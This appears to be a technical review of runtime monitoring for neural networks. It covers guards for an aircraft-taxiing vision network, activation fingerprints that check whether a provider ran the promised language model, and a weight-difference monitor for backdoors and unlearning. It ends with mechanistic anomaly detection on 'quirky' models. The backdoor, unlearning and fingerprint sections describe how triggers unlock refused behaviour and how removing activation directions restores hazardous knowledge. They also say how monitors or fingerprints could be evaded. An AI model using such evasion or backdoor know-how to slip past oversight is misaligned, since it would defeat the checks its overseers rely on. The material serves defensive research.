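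In the toy network, the solver would look for an image with h₁ above 0 and y at or below 0. It would find one at (0.9, 0.8), perhaps with glare brightening both pixels. The activations are 0.1 and 0.3, and the output is −0.2, so the rule is false.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* describes two remedies. One is to fix every neuron in the layer to its state in a single supporting image, which gives the rule "if h₁ is on and h₂ is off, y is positive". This is easy to prove, because when h₂ is 0, y equals h₁, which is positive. The proof covers every image that meets the conditions, including images nobody has recorded.

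The other remedy is to add the counterexample to the data and rebuild the tree. The new tree would split on h₂ and produce "if h₂ is off, y is positive". That rule fails at (0.2, 0.3), where y is 0, so the process needs another round.

For larger networks, the 2025 tool uses a solver called Marabou. The tool first narrows the claim by limiting every pixel and every neuron in the layer to the range found among the rule's supporting images. If the proof still fails, the tool fixes the layer's activations to those of one image. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels. This last attempt always succeeds because it covers a single image already known to satisfy the rule.

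A "proved" rule can cover a large region of possible images or just one. A monitor that checks only the rule's neuron conditions may apply the rule to images outside the region the solver examined.

Gopinath and colleagues tried the tool on a small digit classifier. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. In a 20-minute attempt to prove a rule for the digit 2, it ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

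TaxiNet was too complex for the solver because it has convolutional layers and its neurons use ELU, a function that curves smoothly towards −1 for negative sums instead of returning zero. Kadron and colleagues tried to train a simpler replacement on the same data but could not make it accurate enough. They obtained proofs only for TinyNet, a much smaller taxiing network that reduces each picture to 16 by 8 brightness values.

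The researchers took runs of consecutive images that satisfied the same rule and recorded the range of values each pixel took within each run. They then tried to prove that the network could not report a position more than 10 metres from the centreline for any image within those ranges. They succeeded for 33 of 111 runs.

These proofs limit only the position the network reports, so an aircraft could be 15 metres from the line while the network reports 3. TaxiNet's developers had already built the limit into the network, so its outputs can never exceed 10 metres. It would be useful to prove that the estimate is close to the true position, but a solver would need a formula for the true position in every possible image, and nobody has one.

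### Statistics in place of proof

Without a proof, an engineer has to rely on how often the rule has held. If a rule holds in all of n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,792 trials, the limit would be 0.17%.

That figure is too optimistic for the five-neuron rule. Prophecy selected the rule because it had no exceptions in the data, so a fair test needs different data. The images are also not independent, because many are consecutive frames that look nearly the same. For the position property, Kadron and colleagues found 62 sequences of such frames, one of them 236 images long. If each sequence counts as one trial, even a fair test with no exceptions would only put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate.

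Separate test images give a better measure of the rules' precision. On 2,777 such images, the rules that predict when the network's estimate is correct were very precise, and the best rules that predict when it is wrong were right more than 70% of the time. That is precise enough to justify discarding an image and taking another.

Rules become less reliable when there are many neurons and few recorded errors. Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules in a vision-language model, using 263,168 activations per image and only 97 misclassified images. With so many neurons to choose from, some will separate the errors from the correct cases by chance. One rule for predicting errors was right for all 21 training images that met its conditions. On new images, it was right for 36% of those that met its conditions and caught 8% of all errors.

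### From rules to a guard

For their guard, Păsăreanu and colleagues used another 5,554 images to look for rules that predict an error of more than one metre or five degrees. One rule has eight conditions on seven neurons, and 755 of the images met all of them. Some of its thresholds are very close to −1, the lower limit of ELU values, which have no upper limit. For example, one neuron must be at or below −0.998 and another above −0.999.

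The guard rejects an image if any of the selected rules applies. The system then takes another picture. After a set number of failures in a row, it gives up or goes into a safe mode. Checking the rules takes little time.

The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images (18%). On the remaining images, the average error fell from 1.185 to 1.07 metres and from 7.86 to 6.39 degrees, a modest improvement given how many images were rejected.

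If headings are sorted into left, straight and right, the published counts show that the network put 3,333 images in the wrong group and the guard rejected 1,143 of them (34%). The guard also rejected 840 of the 7,775 images in the correct group (11%). Some of these 840 rejections may have been justified, because each group spans about 23 degrees and the guard is meant to detect errors of more than five degrees.

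### The whole loop

A lower average error doesn't show how much safer the aircraft is. A single bad estimate may do no harm if the next one corrects it, but several in a row can steer the aircraft off the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore analysed the camera, network, controller and aircraft together.

No solver can handle every possible camera image, so they replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. For a true state s and an estimate s′, the table gives

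α(s, s′) = images in state s that the network estimated as s′ / all images in state s

For example, 7,035 images showed an aircraft heading straight. The network estimated the heading as straight for 4,748 of them (a probability of 0.675), left for 2,139 (0.304) and right for 148 (0.021). The researchers made a second table for the guarded system, using only the images that passed the guard.

Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five strips. The middle strip extends 1.6 metres on either side of the centreline, and the outer strips end 8 metres from it. Combining the five strips with three headings gives 15 safe states. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the table, the controller chooses left, right or straight, and the aircraft moves to its next state. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

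The paper shows the results as charts. The numbers below are calculated from its published model. An aircraft starting on the centreline takes at least three steering decisions to leave the taxiway, and nearly all the risk comes from one sequence of decisions.

| True state | Wrong decision | Probability without guard | Probability with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the centreline, heading straight | Turn right | 0.266 | 0.237 |
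| Right of the line, heading right | Go straight | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| Far right, heading right | Go straight | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| All three in a row | Leaves the taxiway | 0.0091 | 0.0039 |

Most of the first probability comes from misread headings. The network places the aircraft on the centreline with a probability of 0.842 and misclassifies a straight heading as left with a probability of 0.304. The probability of both is 0.256, and in that case the controller turns the aircraft right when it should keep it straight.

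The guard reduces the risk that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, but not to a level any airport would accept. After three decisions, the risk is about 0.9% without the guard and 0.4% with it, a reduction of more than half. After 29 decisions, it is about 21% without the guard and 14% with it, a reduction of about a third.

The percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. They also treat errors in position and heading as independent, which keeps the model simple.

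The model also draws a new, independent estimate at every step. But a shadow that causes an error in one picture will probably still be there in the next, so the probability of three wrong decisions in a row would be higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

Retries raise the same problem. If each picture independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But dirt on the lens could easily cause all ten. The model also assumes that the aircraft doesn't move during retries, so they carry no penalty.

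The researchers also calculated confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of images but not for the possibility that the images are unrepresentative. The calculations were slow and, within a two-hour limit, covered only the three-decision case. Even for that case, the researchers had to treat any error that never occurred in the data as impossible. For example, the network never mistook the far left of the taxiway for the right side, but with only 398 far-left images, the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 0.75%.

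### Checking the signals around the network

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, monitor the same kind of taxiing system without reading any neurons. Their monitor, R2U2, reads signals once a second, including the network's two outputs and how fast these change, the aircraft's speed, the local time, and the brightness and blur of the camera image.

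Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, which can express how long a condition lasts. One rule forbids the aircraft from being near the right edge and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds. Others require that the outputs neither freeze nor jump around. The rules allow brief violations to avoid too many false alarms.

An earlier paper, He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, gives a rule for large heading errors:

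always ((|heading| > 10°) until, within 9 seconds, (|heading| ≤ 8°))

With one reading per second, reported headings of 12, 12, 11 and 7 degrees satisfy the rule, but a heading that stays at 12 violates it. According to the paper, the rule should raise an alarm when a large error lasts for more than 10 seconds. But as printed, this hand-written rule is also violated as soon as the heading is 9 degrees, because 9 is neither above 10 nor at most 8.

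Many of the thresholds come from SYSAI, a tool that runs the taxiing system in a flight simulator and builds a statistical model of when taxiing succeeds. A run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI mostly tests conditions near the boundary between success and failure, where each run is most informative.

The 2022 analysis found that one network, trained on images from 9 a.m., did badly in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. The monitor by He and Schumann therefore allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. This window may be too long, since the analysis found good results only until about 1 p.m.

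SYSAI also showed that a speck of dirt on the lens is harmless in most places but dangerous in a few, such as near the horizon. A monitor with a map of the dangerous places can ignore dirt elsewhere. If dirt appears in a dangerous place, the system can switch to a second network that is less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt. If neither network is suitable, a conventional fallback takes over, which could stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

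R2U2 can detect an unsuitable situation before the network makes a mistake. Unlike a guard that examines one image at a time, it can also detect implausible behaviour over time. The navigation system supplies the aircraft's starting position and speed, but none of the listed rules compares the network's later estimates with an independent position. If the network consistently places the aircraft two metres too far to the left, its outputs may therefore look normal. A neuron rule could catch this error if the recordings contained similar errors.

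Neither paper gives detection or false alarm rates for the monitor. Although the monitor reads no internal data, the map of dangerous dirt positions and the rules for switching apply to particular trained networks, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining.

### What the runway requires

The main objection to neuron rules is that they describe what the network did on recorded images, whereas the safety requirement concerns the aircraft's position. In the toy network, suppose a sunlit puddle brightens the left pixel while the aircraft is to the left of the line. With pixels of 0.9 and 0.1, h₁ is on and h₂ is off, so the proved rule correctly predicts a positive output, even though that output is wrong for the aircraft's position.

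This objection applies less to rules for errors, because Prophecy learns them by comparing estimates with true positions. These rules contain some information about the runway, but only about the kinds of error in the recordings. For example, rules learned from morning images cannot be expected to cover errors caused by an afternoon shadow.

One partial check is to look at which parts of an image influence the neurons in a rule. Kadron and colleagues found that for a rule about correct positions, the important pixels lay between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, as experts expected. For a rule about errors, a blue line on the ground seemed to confuse the network in one scene, and in another no pixels stood out. These examples make the rules more believable, but there are only a few of them, and people judged them by eye.

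Another approach starts from the safety requirement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the controller and the aircraft without the network, and works out which sequences of the network's estimates keep the aircraft safe. The result is a small monitor that reads only the network's outputs.

In the 15-state model, the monitor can follow the aircraft's true state because the estimates determine the steering, and the steering determines the movement. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and the first estimates make the controller turn right, the aircraft is then right of the line and heading right. If the next estimates make the controller go straight, the aircraft must be at the far right. Only a left turn is safe from there, so the monitor must reject any estimates that would lead to another decision.

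This guarantee holds for any network, including a retrained one, and needs no representative images, but it depends on the model of the aircraft. A gust of wind or a slippery surface can move the aircraft to a state that the monitor does not account for. A strict monitor may also reject many estimates, so the researchers calculate how often a real network would violate the monitor's conditions.

Rules could also refer to things that people recognise. A monitor might check that the network has detected a centreline before it reports a position, or that every head found by a pedestrian-detection network belongs to a person. An engineer could compare such rules directly with a written requirement, which is hard to do with conditions on numbered neurons.

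Prophecy can learn rules that link activations to labelled features of an image, and Gopinath and colleagues suggest using them for testing, debugging and requirements analysis. There is still little evidence for using them as runtime monitors, and the tool paper gives no detection or false alarm rates for such a monitor. The engineer also needs labelled images for every feature, and the rules, like the network, can fail to recognise a feature.

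## Checking a language model against a trusted copy

Engineers can compare a network's estimate of a taxiing aircraft's position with the measured position, but a chatbot's answer rarely has one correct version to compare it with. Someone with a trusted copy of the model can still find out whether the promised model computed the answer and what later training added to the model.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, which has 4,096 numbers in a fairly small model such as Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer combines this vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler uses the scores to pick the next token, usually with some randomness, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the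 text. Fine-tuning trains a finished model, called the base model, further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.

### Was this the promised model?

Many companies sell access to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The customer names a model, sends a prompt and gets text back. A provider can save money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, or by running a smaller model under the same name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not statistically match those of the original weights.

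The cause can also be an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at the AI company Anthropic that stopped the sampler from picking the most likely tokens. Nobody noticed for weeks, although the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

An activation fingerprint is a compressed record of a model's internal values that the provider stores while generating an answer. A checker runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy with the same weights, recomputes the values and compares them with the record.

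*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the fingerprint from the running vector after the last layer. Once every 32 tokens, the provider selects the 128 largest values and their positions. At 4 bytes per position and 2 bytes per value, a plain list would take 768 bytes. The provider instead stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes less space.

With only two values, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the largest values are 4 at position 1 and 8 at position 3. The line y = 2x + 2 passes through both points, so the provider stores only the coefficients 2 and 2. A checker whose own largest values are also at positions 1 and 3 puts those positions into the formula and gets 4 and 8, which it compares with its own values. If the checker's largest values are at positions 2 and 5, the formula gives 6 and 12, which would match the checker's values only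 by luck.

The real fingerprint has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each and takes 258 bytes in total. Storing the whole vector for each of the 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes.

### Why two honest runs disagree

Honest providers would fail a test that required the two sets of values to be equal. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In the 16-bit format that many language models use, numbers between 256 and 512 come in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the computer rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

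A layer adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and graphics processors split these sums into parts that run in parallel. Servers also process several customers' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the way the processor splits a sum can depend on the size of the batch, and that the resulting small differences in the sums carry over from layer to layer and token to token until they change the text. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines names varying server load, which changes the batch size, as the main reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with no randomness in the sampler, produced 80 different answers.

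Different hardware can also produce different results. One device usually repeats its results exactly, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two chip designs may use different programs for the same multiplication, and their circuits round intermediate results differently.

Programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of server load remove much of the variation in results on fixed hardware. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt them. A checker with the same chip and software as the provider could then require an exact match, but an honest provider whose hardware differs from the checker's would still fail.

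Rounding affects small values most, so Ong and colleagues keep the largest ones. They compared 2,000 answers with their recomputed versions at the 2,048th token. Among the 128 largest values, 99.5% had the same exponent bits in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values. In about 16,000 cases, the two exponents differed by 100 or more, usually because two nearly equal numbers cancelled to exactly zero in one run but not the other.

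### Setting the tolerance

Ong and colleagues ran the correct models on different chips and with different software and counted how many of the 128 exponents differed between provider and checker. They then switched the provider to another model or added hidden instructions to the prompt.

| What the provider ran | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Correct model, various chips | At most 20 |
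| Correct model, various attention software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

They set the limit at 38. Two more limits, on the differences in the fraction bits, catch a provider that computes in 16 bits when it promised 32. In that test the exponents could all match, but the fractions differed by an average of at least 27,892 units, and the limit was 256.

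The fingerprints made no errors in these tests, but the researchers chose the limits after seeing the results. Any exponent limit from 28 to 66 would have separated the cases in the table equally well. Even with a limit fixed in advance, a test with no false alarms on 400 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75% per prompt.

The gap also closes when the provider's change is smaller. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, gives a single distance, which makes this easy to see. Both sides multiply the running vector a by the same random matrix P, which reduces it to a few numbers. The checker then measures the distance between the results:

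d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

where â is the checker's vector. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so vectors that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart.

Take a vector of four numbers and the matrix

P = ½ [1 1 1 1; 1 −1 1 −1]

Suppose the provider's vector is (8, 1, 2, 1), which has the fingerprint (6, 4). The trusted copy rounds slightly differently and computes (8, 1, 2.1, 1), which has the fingerprint (6.05, 4.05). The two fingerprints are about 0.07 apart. Suppose also that this distance never exceeds 0.08 in honest runs on several machines, so the checker sets the tolerance at 0.1. This provider passes. A provider that uses lower precision and gets (7.6, 1.2, 2, 1) has the fingerprint (5.9, 3.7), which is about 0.38 from the trusted copy's, and fails.

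To also accept an honest provider whose software gives distances of up to 0.4, the checker has to raise the tolerance above 0.4. The lower-precision provider then passes too, and so does any other change that moves the fingerprint by less than the tolerance, whatever its effect on the answers.

The checker can recover some of the lost sensitivity by averaging over many tokens, because rounding errors vary from token to token while a systematic change consistently raises the average. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Their score resembles AUROC but counts only performance at false alarm rates below 1%, where 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect. On the noisiest model, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with a score of 1.000. For a subtler change, storing the values for earlier tokens in 8 bits, the score was close to chance with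 one token and took 16 tokens to reach 0.998.

Their fingerprints also need less storage than TOPLOC's. To reach a score of 0.999 against the 8-bit storage on Llama 3.1 8B, they needed 0.31 bytes per token, compared with 0.63 for TOPLOC. When the noisiest model ran on one type of chip and the checker on another, they needed 7.25 bytes and TOPLOC needed 32.

### Text that the model did not choose

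A valid fingerprint shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider can generate an answer with a smaller model, run the promised model over the finished text once, and store a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this.

A cheating provider could still save money, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would have to run the correct model anyway and so would pay the costs it was trying to avoid. A model that generates text has to run through its layers again for every new token, whereas a model that reads a finished text can process all the tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times as many tokens in the same time.

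Their other method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens without reading activations. The sampler adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the checker knows the seed for the provider's random numbers, it can repeat the choice. Suppose the trusted copy's totals are 2.4 for "dog" and 2.3 for "cat". If the provider returned "cat", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. A returned token with a total of −1 would leave a gap of 3.4, which is much harder to explain.

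The provider and checker usually pick the same token even when the provider has changed something. With 4-bit weights, the noisiest model still matched the trusted copy on 93% of tokens. Matching tokens show no difference, so the method needs far more text than a fingerprint does. On that model, it took about 1,000 tokens to reach a score of 1.000 against 4-bit weights and 10,000 against the 8-bit storage. But the method also checks the sampler, where Anthropic's bug was.

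Karvonen and colleagues ran into the tolerance problem with the same model. When they ran it correctly with a different software library, the average gap was 0.06. The average was 0.02 with 8-bit storage and 0.05 with 4-bit weights, not counting tokens that the checker's sampler would have excluded. A tolerance on the average gap that accepted the correct run would also have accepted both changes. They left the library out of their main tests and say that users have to decide which differences to accept.

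### What a check costs

On a model with 13 billion parameters, TOPLOC's fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider, and a check took 81 milliseconds. Of the alternatives, a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct gives the strongest guarantee. Ong and colleagues estimate that, for a model of that size, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days and verifying the proof another 18.

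The checker needs a graphics processor and the full weights, but it doesn't have to check every answer. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model that learned from answers generated on outsiders' computers. TOPLOC checked these answers up to 100 times faster than they were generated. The computers' owners did not know which answers the project would check, and they lost rewards if a checked answer failed. If a provider cheats on 100 answers and the checker picks 5% of all answers at random, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%, provided that the check detects every fraudulent answer it examines.

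*TensorCommitments* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that TOPLOC misses changes that barely affect the last layer's activations, such as noise in early layers, small edits to the weights or a swapped name in the prompt. Ong and colleagues agree that slight fine-tuning is hard to detect this way.

### What did fine-tuning add?

Anyone who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other, which can reveal changes that are hard to notice in a few activations. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use this difference to build a monitor. They focus mainly on backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret phrase, called the trigger, appears in the prompt. It may then, for example, answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

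Recordings of ordinary behaviour are not very useful for finding backdoors because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the main directions of variation in the activations of one backdoored model. Prompts with the trigger stood out when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten.

The weights contain a trace of the trigger even if nobody has recorded it in use. Write the change in one weight matrix as

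ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. In each part, v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is the direction in which the part pushes the layer's output, and σ is the strength of the push.

Suppose fine-tuning changed a small matrix by

ΔW = [0 0; 3 0]

This matrix has only one part, which multiplies the first input number by 3 and adds the result to the second output number, so v is (1, 0), u is (0, 1) and σ is 3. Suppose the first input number is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the running vector after this layer is (4, 1) for an ordinary prompt. The trigger changes that vector to (4, 4).

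The monitor uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the running vector points along u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity with u is about 0.24 for (4, 1) and about 0.71 for (4, 4). If ordinary conversations gave values between −0.1 and 0.4, the monitor flags the prompt with the trigger because 0.71 is outside that range.

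The full monitor uses the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer except the last three. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest similarity in ordinary conversations, and it flags an input if any token's similarity falls outside that range. It is a box monitor like the one for image classifiers, except that the weight difference determines which directions it uses.

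Zhong and Raghunathan also derive an upper limit on the false alarm rate. If the monitor has recorded n − 1 ordinary inputs and the next input comes from the same source, its value along any one direction has a 1/n chance of being the highest of all n and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,160 monitored directions, so the limit after 45,000 conversations would be about 5% with one range per direction. This monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which doubles the limit to about 10%. The measured rates were much lower. The limit applies only while new inputs resemble the recorded ones, so a new group of users could raise the rate.

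### Backdoors and "forgotten" knowledge

The researchers recorded ranges from real and synthetic chatbot conversations, then tested the monitor on prompts with triggers. They also tested it on models that had undergone "unlearning", which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge of a subject, to see whether it flagged questions about that subject. The table gives the share of cases flagged by the end of the model's answer and the false alarm rates on ordinary conversations and on exam questions.

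| Fine-tuned model | Flagged | False alarms, conversations | False alarms, exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by light fine-tuning, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| The same, any of several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, two trigger types | 100% | 0.56–0.59% | 0.10–0.12% |
| The same, any of several triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor by poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |
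| Harry Potter unlearned | 91.0% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking unlearned | 36.2% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Harmful content unlearned | 95.4% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the model with 66.7%. They believe the monitor did worse on this model because its triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and had widened the recorded ranges. When they repeated the experiment with invented words as triggers, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the model began to answer, up from 27%. By the end of the answer, it had flagged only 69.7%, so common words explain only part of the weakness.

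The results also depend on how the backdoored models were made. In an earlier version of the work, the fully fine-tuned models were trained on a small, uneven dataset and often wrote incoherent text. On those models, the monitor caught 99%, 56% and 73% of the three types of backdoor. The current figures of 100%, 100% and 93% come from new models trained on better data. An attacker doesn't have to produce a coherent model, but has good reason to, since customers would stop using an incoherent one.

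A black-box detector called BEAT did much worse than the weight monitor on the five models trained on poisoned human feedback. At a 2% false alarm rate, BEAT caught 0.3% to 32% of the attacks, while the weight monitor caught at least 98.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan tested BEAT on more varied conversations than its developers had used, including attempts by ordinary users to get around the safety rules, which are hard to tell apart from backdoors.

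If triggers are very rare, most alarms will be false even when the false alarm rate is below 1%. The monitor widens its ranges after each alarm, which prevents repeated false alarms. But a second prompt with the same trigger may then pass undetected, so an operator has to act on the first alarm.

Two of the unlearned models still contained the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Zhong and Raghunathan restored about 77% of one model's original performance on hazardous biology by removing certain directions from its activations. Another model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 9.6% to 82% after a similar change and a short addition to the prompt. Anyone with the weights can therefore use the same directions to disable a safety measure.

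An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to evade it by reordering the numbers in the running vector and changing the weights to match. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the difference in weights would then be suspiciously large, but they do not claim that the monitor withstands deliberate evasion.

### When the copy is wrong

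A matching fingerprint shows that the provider's model and the trusted copy computed nearly the same thing. They still match if both contain the same error. For example, Token-DiFR could have caught Anthropic's sampling bug only if the checker's software did not have the same bug. Similarly, a model that gives false medical advice passes every check as long as the copy gives the same advice.

A mismatch doesn't show that the provider's version is worse. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to check five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two served versions close to the ones they advertised, and the other three differed more from the trusted copy. Two of those three used an older conversation format with an older built-in instruction, which probably explains much of the difference.

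The checker also needs a copy of the model. If a company keeps its weights secret, its customers don't have a copy, so only the company can run these checks.

For the weight monitor, the trusted copy is the base model. A backdoor already in the base model is in both sets of weights, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the main directions of the fine-tuned weights instead, without the base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

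## Detecting anomalous language-model behaviour from trusted recordings

Mechanistic anomaly detection takes as its reference a set of recordings from cases where people trust the model's behaviour. It flags a new case if the model seems to reach its output in a different way. Unlike fingerprints and weight differences, it needs no second copy of the model.

The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 research agenda from the Alignment Research Center. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned.) In the main example, a model predicts what a vault's cameras will show over the next hour. When it predicts that a diamond will stay in view, the usual reason is that nobody will take the diamond. But it would also predict a visible diamond if it predicted that a thief would leave a fake or tamper with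 the cameras. The Center plans to explain, from the model's weights, why it predicts a visible diamond in ordinary cases, and then check whether that explanation covers the new case.

An unfamiliar input is not necessarily an anomaly in this sense, because the model may process it in the usual way. The plan requires a precise definition of "explanation", which the Center did not have. Most of the later experiments instead measure how far a model's internal values are from the recorded ones. This is much easier, but as with other activation monitors, an alarm may only mean that the input is unusual.

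### Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model that reaches its answers in two known ways. Mallen and Belrose (2023), of the research group EleutherAI, built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it named Bob. Five of the sets were arithmetic. The others covered capital cities, the hemisphere a city lies in, city populations, authors, science questions (SciQ), whether a text is positive or negative, and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference).

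When adding numbers, Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. If the statement is 12 + 14 = 27, he and Alice both correctly call it false. A detector should still flag Bob, because the alarm is about how the model reached the answer.

Mallen and Belrose's detector reached an AUROC of 0.94. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character. Their trusted recordings came from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test cases came from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names for each character. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not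 hard ones. A good detector should not flag new names or harder questions, but should still flag the Bob character. With one standard detector, the extra names made the problem harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition (which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum).

### Activations and attribution scores

The simplest detectors record the model's running vector at several layers and measure how far a new vector is from the trusted ones. Some use Mahalanobis distance, and others use the local outlier factor, which compares how densely trusted vectors surround the new one with how densely they surround its neighbours.

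Attribution scores are meant to come closer to the mechanism. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers estimated how the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if they replaced one head's output with its average output. Attribution patching approximates this from a gradient:

change ≈ (ā − a) · g

where a is the head's output, ā its average and g the gradient of the gap with respect to that output. If a is (2, 1), ā is (1, 1) and g is (0.5, 0.3), the change is −0.5, so this head was pushing the answer towards "Yes". The effects of all the heads in a layer form a vector, which a detector can score in the same way as activations. If Bob's answers depend on different heads from Alice's, these vectors should differ.

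A variant called probe shift measures how the same replacements affect a probe that predicts the model's answer. Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions, which averaged 0.64 on Mistral 7B. Another test, which measured how much the answer changed when they rephrased the question, averaged 0.51, about chance.

### Single inputs and batches

An "online" detector scores each input as it arrives, using only the trusted recordings for reference. An "offline" detector also uses the whole batch of test inputs, without labels showing which ones came from Bob. An operator who has to stop the first harmful act needs an online detector, but an offline one is enough if the operator can collect cases and improve the system gradually.

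The best offline method, quantum entropy, gives more weight to directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data did. Suppose each case has two activations, both averaging 0 in trusted cases, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. A harmless case at (9, 0) and one of Bob's at (0, 3) are both three standard deviations from the average, so their Mahalanobis distances are equal. Now suppose half of a batch comes from Bob, and his cases average 3 on the second activation. After dividing each activation by its trusted standard deviation, the batch has a variance of 1 on the first and 3.25 on the second. The method therefore gives the second activation more weight, and Bob's case scores higher than the harmless one.

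This depends on many anomalies being of the same kind, as Bob's are. If each anomaly were different, the batch might have no common direction.

### Results by task

Johnston and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROCs for scores combined across layers. The activation and attribution columns use the local outlier factor on single inputs, and the batch columns use quantum entropy on activations.

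| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Mistral, batch | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
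| Squaring | – | 0.966 | – | 0.915 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.622 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.479 | 0.538 |
| Natural language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.410 | 0.386 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.659 | 0.789 |

No detector worked on every task. Arithmetic was easy for nearly all of them and SciQ defeated them all.

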